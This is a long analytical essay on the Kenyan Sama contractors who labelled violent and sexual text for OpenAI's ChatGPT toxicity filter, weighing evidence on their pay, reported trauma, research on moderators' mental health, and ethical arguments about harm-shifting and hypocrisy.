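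Within weeks, Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Sama told TIME that the agreement had not mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI sent instructions covering "some illegal categories" only after work had begun. Sama's East African staff objected, and the company ended the trial and gave notice on the remaining projects. It also dismissed the employees who had accepted the request without proper vetting. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted C4 images and had not opened the files, so it could not confirm what was in them.

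Four Sama employees said managers in Nairobi gave them another reason, that the company was leaving because of TIME's article about its Facebook moderators, published on 14 February. Three days after the article, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues: "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." By then executives were dealing with worried clients, and a subsidiary of the airline Lufthansa had asked Sama to remove evidence of their relationship from its website.

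The dates fit the second explanation well but do not rule out the first, because the image trial took place in the same month and TIME does not give the day staff objected. The explanations may both be true, since Sama was already in the news for exposing Africans to horrific images and so had an extra reason to drop a client whose instructions mentioned illegal ones. Sama later gave The Wall Street Journal a shorter version of the first explanation, a dispute with OpenAI over "a related project".

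The workers learned of the decision at a meeting with Sama's human resources staff in late February. One recalled being told that the company no longer wanted to expose them to such content. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," this worker told TIME. Most of the three dozen workers moved to lower-paying projects without the bonus for explicit content, which had been nearly 30% of an agent's fixed pay. Others lost their jobs. Sama sent its last batch of labels in March. Both companies said OpenAI never paid the full $200,000, and OpenAI put the value of the contracts at about $150,000.

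In January 2023 Sama announced that it would give up all its remaining work on sensitive content, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook, and cut about 200 jobs in Nairobi. The workers who said the labelling had hurt them had objected to the pay, the pace and the lack of proper help, but had not asked for the work to end. When it did, they earned less and still had the memories.

### Workers who gave their names

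Four months after TIME's article, *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* (Kantrowitz, 2023) profiled Richard Mathenge, who had led one of the teams. Sama had moved him to the OpenAI project from labelling laser scans of roads for self-driving cars. He described working nine-hour shifts, five days a week, which makes the small number of hours in the contracts harder to understand. He said his team grew withdrawn and he could tell that people no longer wanted to come to work.

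In TheWrap's version of the article, *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, Mathenge said the pay was about $1 an hour and sometimes less. That is below TIME's range, but he may have left out the bonus. For a 45-hour week, an agent's basic salary comes to about 87 cents an hour, or about $1.23 with the bonus. OpenAI said it had believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour. The $12.50 was the fee to Sama, and a client that buys labour through an outsourcing firm should expect wages to be much lower.

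*Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* (Hendrix, 2023) gives a fuller account from Mathenge of his dispute with Sama. Before the project started, Sama had told workers to ask for counselling whenever they needed it, but Mathenge said nothing happened when they did. He raised the matter with management, then went to a director's office and said the team would have to act for itself if things did not change. He believes his managers saw this as arrogance, and he lost his contract.

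Sama's statements are hard to reconcile with this. It claimed that its leadership was unaware of the psychological impact, and it said in TIME's *Mophat Okinyi* (2024) that nobody had brought it "claims of mental health issues and/or family breakdowns" during the workers' employment. The first statement conflicts more directly with Mathenge's account and with that of the anonymous worker who reported repeated refusals. The second could be literally true even if Mathenge's account is right, because a worker may ask for counselling without reporting an illness or a divorce. Emails or counselling records could settle this, but these reports contain none.

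Okinyi, who worked with Mathenge, read sexual content, including descriptions of child abuse, and told Kantrowitz that it led to insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks. He told Hao that he had pulled away from his young stepdaughter because seeing a child brought back what he had read. He had not told his wife what the job involved. One evening he came home and found that she and the girl had gone. She later told him that he was not the man she had married. She declined to speak to the Journal.

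Alex Kairu, on the violence team, told The Wall Street Journal that he had nightmares, feared being among people and asked his brother to keep him company before he slept. Bill Mulinya, a team leader, said it was impossible to read the passages without picturing what they described. Perrigo had doubted this because the Facebook moderators he had met viewed images and videos. He told CJR that he understood only when a source explained how the texts built up in the mind over weeks and months.

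These interviews match TIME's account of the kind of material, the $12.50 fee and the early end of the project. The Journal reported about 50 workers, compared with TIME's three dozen, perhaps because it included supervisors or people who joined later. It also reported pay of about $1.50 to $3.75 an hour, almost identical to the range Sama gave, without attributing the figures to anyone. Hao's interviewees also said they did not know at first that the client was OpenAI.

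Most of the workers did not reject the purpose of the work. Mathenge said he and his colleagues were "very proud" of it. Okinyi was glad to see people using ChatGPT safely, but he asked the Journal whether what he had put in was worth what he got back.

The contracts, payslips and billing records are good evidence of what OpenAI bought and roughly what Sama paid. Interviews with the workers are good evidence that some of them suffered badly and attributed this to the job, but they can't establish how common such suffering was among the three dozen or 50 people involved, because reporters spoke only to those willing to talk. Several of the named workers were also organising a union. Some of TIME's anonymous sources may have later given their names, so adding the two groups together could count people twice. The interviewees also lived through a pandemic and lost well-paid work. Either can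 cause anxiety and sleeplessness, though neither would explain intrusive images of scenes from the texts.

Workers have since told CBS News that projects for Meta and OpenAI harmed them mentally. These further cases make it less likely that the first few were flukes, but they do not show how common such harm was. Measuring that requires a survey. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), 83.3% of respondents who had worked for Sama reported emotional stress, but that figure covers Sama's workers generally, and stress is a much milder condition than the one Okinyi described. The Sama case also cannot show what happened at other contractors. Perrigo told CJR that Sama was the only one known to have done this work for ChatGPT.

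TIME disclosed in its 2024 profile of Okinyi that its owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, an investor in Sama. If this tie biased TIME's coverage, it was probably in Sama's favour.

### A filter mistaken for human feedback training

OpenAI confirmed to TIME that the Kenyan workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT, and said their work had also helped remove toxic material from training data. Mathenge's account to Kantrowitz fits this description. He said his team sorted passages into child sexual abuse, erotic content, illegal content, non-sexual content and a few other categories. This kind of labelling is used to build a filter and differs from the ranking of answers on which human feedback training (RLHF) depends.

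Many later accounts have merged the two. TheWrap introduced Mathenge's job as part of RLHF, then discussed the human toll of aligning AI with our values. Specialist papers have done something similar. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a long technical critique of RLHF, used the Kenyans' wages as its example of the method's social and economic costs. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), a paper on poorer countries and the governance of catastrophic AI risk, cited the TIME article in its section on RLHF labour.

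The mistake is easy to make because both methods depend on people labelling text, and ChatGPT used both. OpenAI added to the confusion when it told ITWeb Africa that human annotation was one of the ways it worked to "collect human feedback". Mathenge also said yes when Hendrix asked whether the job had included giving ChatGPT adversarial prompts, which would make the job partly red teaming. But he answered briefly, the question was leading, and neither TIME's documents nor the workers who spoke to Hao mention such a task. Some workers may have tried it, but OpenAI did not hire Sama to do it.

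In *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, a Scientific American interview about her 2025 book, Hao contrasted the filter workers with Winnie, a Kenyan woman who did RLHF tasks through Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI. Winnie's material was not necessarily traumatic, but she could wait months for a task and then work 22 hours at a stretch to earn as much as possible while it lasted. Better counselling would have done little about those conditions, so her case called for a different remedy from that of Okinyi, whose problem was the texts he had to read.

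The evidence connects the Kenyan workers to a filter that made a commercial chatbot less offensive, rather than to the rankings used in RLHF. This matters to the dispute because if they had supplied those rankings, critics could have connected their trauma directly to research on preventing catastrophe. The workers are still connected to that research, because the same company also did it, but more loosely than many retellings imply.

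Other details changed as the story spread. Brown Political Review's *AI's Unethical Underbelly* correctly described a filter, but it stated the quota of 150 to 250 passages as fact and left out Sama's figure of 70. It also wrote that workers "widely reported" frequent refusals of counselling, though TIME attributed this claim to only one worker. According to a Quartz headline listed in the AI Incident Database's *Kenyan Data Annotators Reported Psychological Trauma from Labeling Graphic Text*, OpenAI underpaid 200 Kenyans and then sacked them. The number probably came from the jobs Sama cut when it stopped moderating for Facebook, and it was Sama that ended the contracts with OpenAI.

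## What surveys and clinical studies show about harm to data workers

Psychologists have started to measure how common trauma is among data workers and how far the work causes it, mostly by studying social media moderators. Reporters' interviews with the Kenyans who labelled text for OpenAI could not show either, and none of the main studies examined those workers. Anyone who applies the results to them has to argue that the jobs are similar.

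### What counts as trauma

People use "trauma" for a terrible experience, for the psychiatric disorder that may follow it and, more loosely, for any serious distress. The disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), has the strictest definition, which requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Since 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's manual has counted repeated or extreme exposure to the details of such events through electronic media, if it is part of a person's job (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, *I've Seen Enough*, 2025). Someone who read descriptions of child abuse all day at work could therefore qualify for the diagnosis, but someone who labelled ordinary pornography probably could not, however much it upset them.

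A patient must also have symptoms, such as intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders, lasting fear or guilt, and constant alertness. Most people who go through a traumatic event never develop the disorder. Gauthier and colleagues cite a figure of 4% for those who do.

*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) distinguishes PTSD from several related conditions. Secondary traumatic stress has similar symptoms but comes from other people's suffering, and is common among social workers and therapists. Vicarious trauma changes how people see themselves and the world, often making them more fearful and cynical. Burnout is emotional exhaustion with a sense of achieving little, and a dull job with an impossible quota can cause it.

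Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 studies that tested questionnaires for mental health conditions in professions similar to data work. They found serious gaps in this research in the regions where companies outsource much of the work, so a score that indicates illness in the United States may not mean the same in Kenya. Few Kenyan workers are likely to get a diagnosis, because the country has 0.2 mental health professionals per 100,000 people, according to figures Gonzalez and Matias cite.

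### Surveys of social media moderators

The best figures on moderators come from three papers. *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* reports an anonymous online survey. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated much of that survey at a single company. Both used the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of anxiety, depression, trauma and everyday functioning over the past week. Gauthier and colleagues gave separate questionnaires for PTSD and depression to one group of moderators in the United States and another abroad.

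| Study | Moderators who took part | Recruitment | Result on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* | 167 who finished the survey, most often based in Europe | Professional networks, social media posts and word of mouth | 34.6% had moderate to severe distress |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 at one company, mostly in Asia | A link passed on by the company | 24.4% had moderate to severe distress |
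| Gauthier and colleagues, international group | 166 in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines | Emails to contractors linked to a large technology company | 25.9% passed the cut-off for PTSD and 48.5% for depression |
| Gauthier and colleagues, US group | 19 in the Seattle area | Emails, social media posts and flyers | 26.3% passed the cut-off for PTSD and 42.1% for depression |

So between a quarter and a third of moderators in the first two surveys were in considerable distress. Spence and DeMarco cite a study in which 17.2% of students scored as badly on the CORE-10. The moderators in their survey averaged 10.7 out of 40, compared with 4.7 in a sample of the general population.

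People hurt by the job may have been more likely to answer a survey that spread through social media. This bias is less of a concern in Spence and DeMarco's company survey, which had an 80% response rate. They found less distress, as one would expect if the bias had inflated the earlier figure, but differences between employers could also explain the gap. A high response rate also doesn't correct for the absence of people who had already quit, who may have been the worst affected.

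Gauthier and colleagues' American study is small but the most informative, because trained clinicians also interviewed the moderators. Five of the 19 scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. The questionnaires are screening tools, and people can score highly on them for reasons other than PTSD, so the 25.9% in the international group is not the share who had the disorder. The paper's 47.8% figure applies only to the 90 international moderators who reported a traumatic exposure.

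There is little doubt that moderators can develop PTSD. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one such patient at a Barcelona hospital. But distress and depression appear to be much more common than PTSD.

The American study also had a comparison group of 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support and did not expect to see disturbing material. They resembled the moderators in age, income and working hours. Clinicians rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as worse, at an average of 5.6 on an 80-point scale compared with 0.04, though 5.6 is well below the level of illness. Three moderators and nobody in the comparison group had a current mood disorder. The paper's claim that moderators were eight times as likely to have one is based on those three people. The groups did not differ reliably on the PTSD and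 depression questionnaires, and the comparison group had more problems with alcohol.

Later writers have sometimes overstated the distress that surveys found. In the first online survey of moderators, 34.6% had moderate to severe distress. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, the paper on red teamers' mental health, gave this figure as 93.1%, which is actually the share who scored outside the healthy range and includes people with low or mild distress.

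These surveys may still underestimate the harm to people with heavier exposure. Only 29% of the moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey saw something distressing every day, and those in Gauthier and colleagues' international survey spent about three hours a day on such material. The Kenyan workers on the OpenAI project described spending nine-hour shifts on it.

### The diagnoses in the Kenyan court case

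Far higher figures came from former Facebook moderators who are suing Meta and Sama in Nairobi. Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, reported that 144 of the 185 claimants volunteered for a psychological assessment. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, classed 81% of those assessed as having severe PTSD. The moderators had worked for Sama between 2019 and 2023, so some were there at the same time as the OpenAI teams. But they moderated social media, including videos of murders and suicides, whereas the OpenAI teams mainly read text.

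Even if none of the 41 claimants who missed the assessment had severe PTSD, Kanyanya's figures would mean that about 63% of all the claimants did. Volunteering for the assessment therefore cannot explain most of the result. Most of it might instead reflect who joined the lawsuit, since moderators who felt well had less reason to sue. The claimants also stood to gain from a diagnosis that depends largely on what patients tell the doctor. The migrant moderators among them sought 140 million Kenyan shillings (more than $1 million) each, according to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. The 81% rate among those assessed is therefore a poor estimate for moderators in general, though this does not mean that the claimants invented their symptoms.

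In an affidavit excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects reports on companies' human rights records, Kanyanya wrote that many of the claimants were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after leaving the work. This suggests that their distress was more than a brief reaction. But they had lost their jobs and gone to court in the meantime, and either could have made their symptoms worse.

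Stockwell does not report which diagnostic test Kanyanya used, or any assessment of Sama workers who had handled harmless material. A much better test of the claim would be for a psychiatrist to examine both groups without knowing which job each person had done. Kanyanya tested 144 people. Martha Dark of Foxglove, the British non-profit supporting the case, went beyond the court's medical reports when she told CNN that the work had traumatised "100 percent of hundreds" of those tested.

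### People who label data for AI

Critics often apply findings about moderators to AI labellers. This is reasonable for labellers who read abusive text to build a toxicity filter, because their task is much the same as moderation, but less reasonable for those who outline cars in photographs. The data labellers in Gauthier and colleagues' study were in the comparison group because they did not expect their work to be disturbing.

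Many people both label data and moderate content. In 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people recruited through technology companies, contractors and referrals (*AURA*, 2024). Of the 36 who labelled data, 24 also moderated content. But most respondents were full-time employees, so they would have had more secure jobs than the Kenyans on short contracts.

It is harder to settle whether text is as harmful as video. "When Testing AI Tests Us" describes a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. They showed physical signs of stress even when they could communicate with the learner only by text, though weaker signs than when they could see and hear her. Text can evidently disturb people who know that nobody is being hurt, but a short experiment cannot show whether months of reading would make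 people ill.

Equidem, which investigates abuses of workers' rights, interviewed 113 moderators and labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). It reported PTSD, dependence on drugs or alcohol, sexual harm and punishment for speaking out. Interviews on this scale can show what kinds of harm occur and whether they recur in different countries, but they do not yield a rate of illness. The results are also difficult to apply to labellers alone because the report pools the two occupations. OpenAI replied that it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025).

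In the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers research and write about their own workplaces. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who wrote one of its testimonies, told 404 Media in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that he spent eight hours a day annotating pornography, then worked a second job posing as an AI sex chatbot for lonely customers. He described insomnia, PTSD and a loss of sexual feeling that damaged his marriage. His account is a good reason to study work that most surveys would miss, but either job, or the combined hours, could have caused his symptoms.

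WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reported a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, run with the Data Labelers Association, a local workers' group. Six in ten called their work mentally exhausting, and nine in ten were worried about the future. Some men had worked 229 paid hours in a month, or about 53 a week, and women worked an average of 20 additional unpaid hours. More than 1,000 people had just lost their jobs because Meta ended a contract with Sama, which gave workers in the industry reason to worry. The survey had no clinical measure, so its results are evidence of exhaustion and insecurity rather than trauma.

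The evidence is thinner still for people who rank answers for RLHF and for red teamers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws its examples of psychological strain mainly from moderation and safety labelling, and acknowledges that direct evidence about people who rank answers is limited. In Zhang and colleagues' research, only nine of the 67 people surveyed and seven of the 22 people interviewed did any red teaming, and only one of those seven did nothing else. Yet *When Testing AI Tests Us* relies on this research for its claims that red teamers suffer moral injury, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. It also cites studies of soldiers who had killed and of slaughterhouse workers, whose situations are rather different from that of a red teamer typing threats to a chatbot.

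### What confidentiality agreements hide

The evidence is thin partly because many of these workers have signed agreements not to discuss their jobs. A Colombian moderator quoted in Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* had nightmares about the content but feared that describing it to a therapist would break the agreement. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, described European moderators' contracts as "really NDAs disguised as work contracts". Some red teamers must also keep secret the faults they find.

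To protect respondents, neither the first online survey of moderators nor Zhang and colleagues' survey asked them to name their employers. That probably made it easier to answer honestly, but it also meant that nobody could use the results to compare employers. Spence and DeMarco had a company's cooperation, but the company would not let them share the data. They note that firms may keep such research private because publishing it could expose them to lawsuits.

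Confidentiality agreements could bias the evidence in either direction. People who still need the job have most reason to stay silent, while those who have left or are suing have less to lose, so public testimony probably over-represents workers who ended up in a dispute. But the agreements also hide current workers who are ill. Lawsuits give claimants a reason to emphasise their symptoms, but they can also bring some of this hidden evidence into the open, and they are one of the few ways for outsiders to see the documents. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* drew on court records, internal emails and the confidentiality agreements themselves.

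Secrecy about the job might worsen workers' mental health. In Gauthier and colleagues' international group, people who had told fewer others about their job tended to have more severe symptoms of depression and, among those with a traumatic exposure, of PTSD. The link could also arise because people who become depressed stop talking about their job.

### Separating the content from the conditions

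Low pay, quotas and insecure contracts can cause distress even when workers see no graphic material. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023), in *The poverty of ethical AI*, found considerable distress at Sama, where most of the work was labelling images to train computer vision. In April and May 2023 they visited three of its centres in Kenya and Uganda and conducted 46 interviews with workers and managers, most of which the company arranged. They separately interviewed current and former workers whom Sama had not chosen.

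Managers told the researchers that most employees might be on yearly contracts, but most workers reported contracts of one or three months, and some had contracts as short as a week. Sama put people "on the bench" between projects, without pay, sometimes for months. Software recorded when workers were idle or in the toilet. Those who missed their targets might stay an extra hour unpaid or come in on Saturday for five or six more. "Physically you are tired, mentally you are tired," one worker said. Workers also described managers who demanded sex from women in return for a job. One payslip showed basic pay of 23,805 shillings a month, below the 27,469 Sama itself had calculated as a living wage.

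Muldoon and colleagues did not measure workers' mental health. They also found that many workers were grateful for the income and that some thought Sama better than its competitors. An earlier randomised trial had found that people who received training and a job at Sama earned 40% more over three years than those who did not. After Muldoon's team presented its findings, Sama raised basic pay to its living wage, made 12-month contracts standard and introduced systems to prevent unpaid overtime. The working conditions the team found are still a plausible cause of anxiety and sleeplessness among people who never saw a violent image.

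The surveys of moderators suggest that both content and conditions matter. In the first online survey, people who saw distressing material every day were in worse health than those who saw it less than once a month. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work and guilt about taking breaks. They inferred that a good workplace protects people. But guilt about breaks may be a symptom of distress, and depressed people may find their colleagues less supportive, so adjusting for these answers could hide some of the harm the content does.

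Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link between symptoms and daily hours of distressing material, but a poorer workplace culture was associated with worse depression. Few of the moderators they studied spent much more than four hours a day on such material, so the result is somewhat reassuring for employers that limit exposure but offers almost no reassurance about longer hours.

A better study would assess people before they started the job, while they worked and after they left. It would compare four groups of workers, covering each combination of graphic or harmless material and secure or insecure working conditions. If the content caused most of the harm, both groups with graphic material would become ill at similar rates. If working conditions did, insecure workers with harmless material would fare nearly as badly as insecure workers with graphic material. If the two compounded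 each other, insecure workers with graphic material would fare much worse than the two separate effects added together. Compounding is quite likely, because a high quota increases the amount of abuse a person reads and leaves less time to see a counsellor.

It would be hard to justify assigning people at random to read about child abuse, but contractors already move staff between projects. Richard Mathenge went from labelling road scans to leading a team on OpenAI's text without changing employer, and most of the OpenAI labellers later moved to other work at Sama. Assessing workers' health before and after those moves, and comparing it with the health of colleagues who stayed on harmless projects, would have given better evidence of how the texts affected people than any of the surveys.

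## The argument that AI safety work moves harm onto poor workers, and the replies

Critics made two accusations based on TIME's report on the Kenyan labellers. The first, harm-shifting, is that techniques presented as safety measures protect users by making badly paid workers read the harmful material instead. The second, hypocrisy, is that OpenAI promised to benefit all of humanity while some workers on its product took home less than $2 an hour. Critics often make both at once, but either could be true without the other.

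### The argument step by step

The clearest version of the harm-shifting argument is in University of Washington's *Who Sees the Dark for AI?*, an essay from May 2026. It starts with a chatbot's polite refusal, "I can't help with that," and works back to the people who collected, labelled and ranked the examples behind it. With the unstated steps filled in, the reasoning goes like this:

1. To make a chatbot filter or refuse harmful material, companies need people to read and label examples of it.
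2. Reading such material in bulk injures many of the people who do it.
3. Users avoid the material only because workers have faced it first.
4. Companies give the work to people who cannot easily refuse it, such as migrants and contract workers in poor countries, and do too little to protect or compensate them.
5. It is wrong to protect one group by placing a serious burden on a poorer group that has little choice and gets little in return.
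6. Conclusion: safety techniques built in this way wrong the workers, even if they make the product better for its users.

OpenAI's technical papers support the claim that human readers were needed, at least in 2022. The claim about injury is reasonable when applied to a group of workers, though the essay slightly overstates it by calling the injuries "predictable". Surveys of social media moderators found considerable distress in a quarter to a third of them, but PTSD seems to be much rarer. The moral premise, that it is wrong to burden the poor to protect others, is mostly implicit, but the essay would have little point without it.

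Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) is mainly about who gets this work and why. Daily Maverick's review, *The new imperialism* (2025), summarises its thesis as a comparison between AI companies and colonial empires, with computing power, data and labour in place of land. Hao recalls in Tech Policy Press' *Decolonizing the Future* that she first set out the idea in a 2021 series, "AI Colonialism", so it is older than TIME's report. In her account, Kenya attracted the industry because it was poor and its government wanted foreign investment, and Venezuela attracted it when the economy collapsed and left educated people with good internet connections willing to work for almost any wage.

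Much of the Venezuelan work was labelling images and transcribing audio, unrelated to toxic content. Hao's evidence therefore strengthens the premise that companies look for workers who can't easily refuse, but it also suggests that safety techniques are only one of many reasons companies use them. The colonial comparison also has limits. Daily Maverick relates an example Hao takes from two economists, the cotton gin, which enriched American farmers while enslaved people had to work longer hours. The example is a fair warning about who gains from a new technology, but the Kenyan labellers, unlike enslaved people, could resign, and some were sorry when the work ended.

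Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), go further and call AI "a con" in which a few companies profit from other people's creative work, data and labour. Emily Bender co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and Alex Hanna is a sociologist who once worked on Google's Ethical AI team. The book presents data workers as organisers as well as victims. A passage reproduced on the reading site Bookrastinating describes how Daniel Motaung and 150 other workers met in Nairobi in 2023 to form the African Content Moderators Union. Bender and Hanna write that Sama had fired Motaung for trying to organise its staff, and that he was suing Sama and Facebook.

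They also object to companies hiding this labour. Bender told Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, that the industry markets its products as fully automated "when it's always people". This helps explain how poor conditions last, since customers who think a machine did the work have no reason to ask how anyone was treated.

### The charge of hypocrisy

When TIME asked OpenAI about the labellers, a spokesperson replied that the company's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health*, published soon after TIME's report, reported the wages alongside news that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of $29 billion. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $200,000, about 0.0007% of that valuation. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a valuation is not cash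 and OpenAI was worth less when it signed the contracts in 2021. Still, the company could have afforded to find out what the labellers earned.

OpenAI also belonged to the Partnership on AI, a coalition that had described the "precarious working conditions" of data workers. Perrigo quotes its suggestion that companies might be hiding their dependence on this labour: "Out of sight is also out of mind." OpenAI can hardly say that nobody could have foreseen the problem, since its own coalition had warned about it.

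The charge of hypocrisy, however, is about OpenAI's character and has little to do with how anyone builds a filter. A company with no noble mission could treat labellers just as badly without being a hypocrite. Underpaying its cleaners would also have made OpenAI a hypocrite, but would have had no bearing on safety techniques. Higher wages would have answered most of the charge, but the labellers would still have had the same texts to read. The charge may apply more to Sama than to OpenAI, since Sama set the wages and advertised itself as an "ethical AI" company.

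### Whether the pay was good by local standards

People who defend the wages usually compare them with what the workers could have earned elsewhere. *Generalizability and hope for AI*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2023, originally covered the Kenyan story in one sentence, which said that the workers earned less than $2 an hour but that this seemed to be more than the Nairobi average of 50 cents.

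A reader objected that this was not a faithful summary. The reader wrote that paying above the market rate did not make the treatment acceptable, and that OpenAI had clearly fallen short of acceptable working conditions, since many workers reported trauma. The newsletter's writer thanked the reader, admitted that they had known too little about the case and replaced the sentence. The new version mentioned trauma, union-breaking and false promises in hiring, and called this "a serious issue".

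The writer deserves credit for the correction, but it introduced a new mistake. The union-breaking and false promises came from the dispute over Sama's moderation work for Facebook, and TIME had not reported either of them in the OpenAI project. The new version also kept the 50-cent average, for which the newsletter gave no source.

Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but TIME offers a better benchmark, the minimum of $1.52 an hour for a receptionist in Nairobi. Agents, the junior labellers, took home 5% to 13% less than that. Sama itself gave the lowest wage as $1.46, which was also below the receptionist's minimum. Only better-paid staff, such as the quality analysts, could earn more than the minimum.

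These are wages after tax, and minimum wages usually apply before tax, so the comparison may understate the agents' pay relative to the receptionist's. Gross pay does not help Sama's case, though, because an agent earned only about $1.23 an hour before commission. That figure includes the bonus for explicit content, such as descriptions of rape and torture. Without the bonus, the agent earned 87 cents, which is nowhere near the receptionist's legal minimum. Daily Maverick reports Hao's finding that the workers earned barely more than the minimum wage, which could also be correct, because Kenyan minimums vary by occupation.

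The 50-cent average would come to less than $100 a month for the same hours. An average that low is possible if it counts casual and irregular work. But the labellers had to read long English texts and apply detailed categories, so the realistic alternative for many of them was probably another office job. AVIF, a small charity that praises Sama, says people earned an average of $2.20 a day before joining the company. An agent on the OpenAI project took home more than five times that for a nine-hour shift. But the charity gives no source for its figure, which covers Sama's recruits in general, and the company deliberately recruited poor people.

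The randomised trial in which training and a job at Sama raised people's earnings by 40% over three years is better evidence. It suggests that Sama paid many of its workers more than they would otherwise have earned. It does not show that the OpenAI work was well paid for an office job in Nairobi, or that it paid enough to live on. The basic salary of 21,000 shillings was about a quarter below the living wage that Sama calculated in 2023, and the bonus for explicit content made up the difference.

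None of these comparisons answers the LessWrong reader's objection. A deal can leave both sides better off and still be unfair, as when a boat's captain charges a drowning man his life savings for a rescue. A decent wage can compensate a worker for the risk of injury and pay for any available treatment, but it doesn't prevent the injury, because the worker still has to read the same passages.

### How effective altruists reacted

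A post on the Effective Altruism Forum in response to TIME's report got a much worse reception than the newsletter. Its writer called the news sickening, said OpenAI should have known better, and proposed that effective altruist organisations hire more people in developing countries and pay them well. Readers voted the post down to a score of minus 23, and the writer decided to withdraw it for lacking nuance.

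One commenter blamed the post's title for its low score and suggested reposting it with a more neutral one. Another, writing from a Ugandan perspective, thought $2 an hour was a pretty good wage for this kind of work in Kenya, and regretted that the low score would stop people seeing the discussion. The original poster replied that the work was turning people into psychiatric patients in a country that could not support them well, but doubted that any country could properly support people doing it.

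The score is poor evidence that effective altruists did not care about the workers, since commenters who disagreed about the wage agreed that the subject was worth discussing. A Kenyan member of the same forum asked whether anyone else worried about technology companies outsourcing such work to poorer countries, and the question got a positive score and serious answers. One respondent disliked the practice but thought it very hard to change by law. The respondent also raised the argument that people take unpleasant jobs because their other options are worse, but found it only partly convincing.

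That argument depends on people knowing what they are agreeing to. Ankers Brailsford, in *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited*, cites testimony from data workers who applied for call-centre jobs and learned what the work was only after signing their contracts. "I feel betrayed and lied to," one of them said. Their consent is a very weak defence of the employer. The OpenAI teams may have been in a different position. Richard Mathenge, for example, already worked for Sama when it moved him to the project. His case depends on whether he could have refused the move and kept his job. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could opt out without penalty, but nobody has shown that Sama honoured this.

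Well-known writers on AI safety seem to have published little about the Kenyan workers. Some may have been indifferent, and others may have thought a content filter was unrelated to their subject.

### A few dozen readers and a million users

About three dozen people labelled text for ChatGPT's filter. OpenAI told TIME that such labelling was "a necessary step" towards tools that could detect harmful content. The obvious defence is that the labelling protected far more people than it exposed, since ChatGPT had more than a million users within a week of its release.

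Filtering can reduce harm as well as shift it, because a worker reads a passage once and the finished filter can then block similar text any number of times. The contracts allow a rough estimate of how much the workers read. At $12.50 an hour, the $150,000 that OpenAI says the contracts were worth would buy 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 nine-hour shifts. That makes roughly 93,000 readings at Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift, or between 200,000 and 333,000 at the workers' figures of 150 to 250. The difference between these estimates may be why TIME wrote of tens of thousands of passages and Hao of hundreds of thousands.

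If there had been no filter and one in ten of ChatGPT's first million users had come across three such passages, that would have been 300,000 readings, about as many as the highest estimate for the workers. ChatGPT kept gaining users after its first week, so the filter probably prevented more exposure than building it required.

But the exposure it required was far more concentrated. Divided equally among 36 people, the estimates come to 2,600 to 9,300 passages each. A user who reads a description of child abuse can close the window, but a labeller has to categorise it and open the next passage. The PTSD diagnosis reflects this difference, since it covers repeated or extreme exposure at work. Serious illness could therefore increase even if such passages are read fewer times overall.

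How much this matters depends partly on values, which Bristow and colleagues found differ between the two camps. Someone who wants the greatest good for the greatest number might accept a few dozen injuries for the sake of millions of users, while someone who puts the worst-off first would not, at least until the company had done what it could for the workers. Yet both should want the company to protect them, just as cities give firefighters breathing apparatus even though residents outnumber them. A large benefit to users is a good reason to build the filter, but also a reason to share the burden, because so many people gain from the labellers' work.

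The reply also depends on how strong the case for the product is. Hao accuses the industry of asking society to accept a "staggering price" now for benefits that will come someday. Bender and Hanna think most of what companies promise for chatbots is hype, and if they are right, the workers suffered for very little. Raju (2025), in *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science*, calls their book a valuable intervention but criticises its reluctance to recognise genuine advances in machine learning. That criticism is fair. People use chatbots because they find them useful, and the filter's benefit to those users did not depend on promises about the future.

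### Product safety and catastrophe

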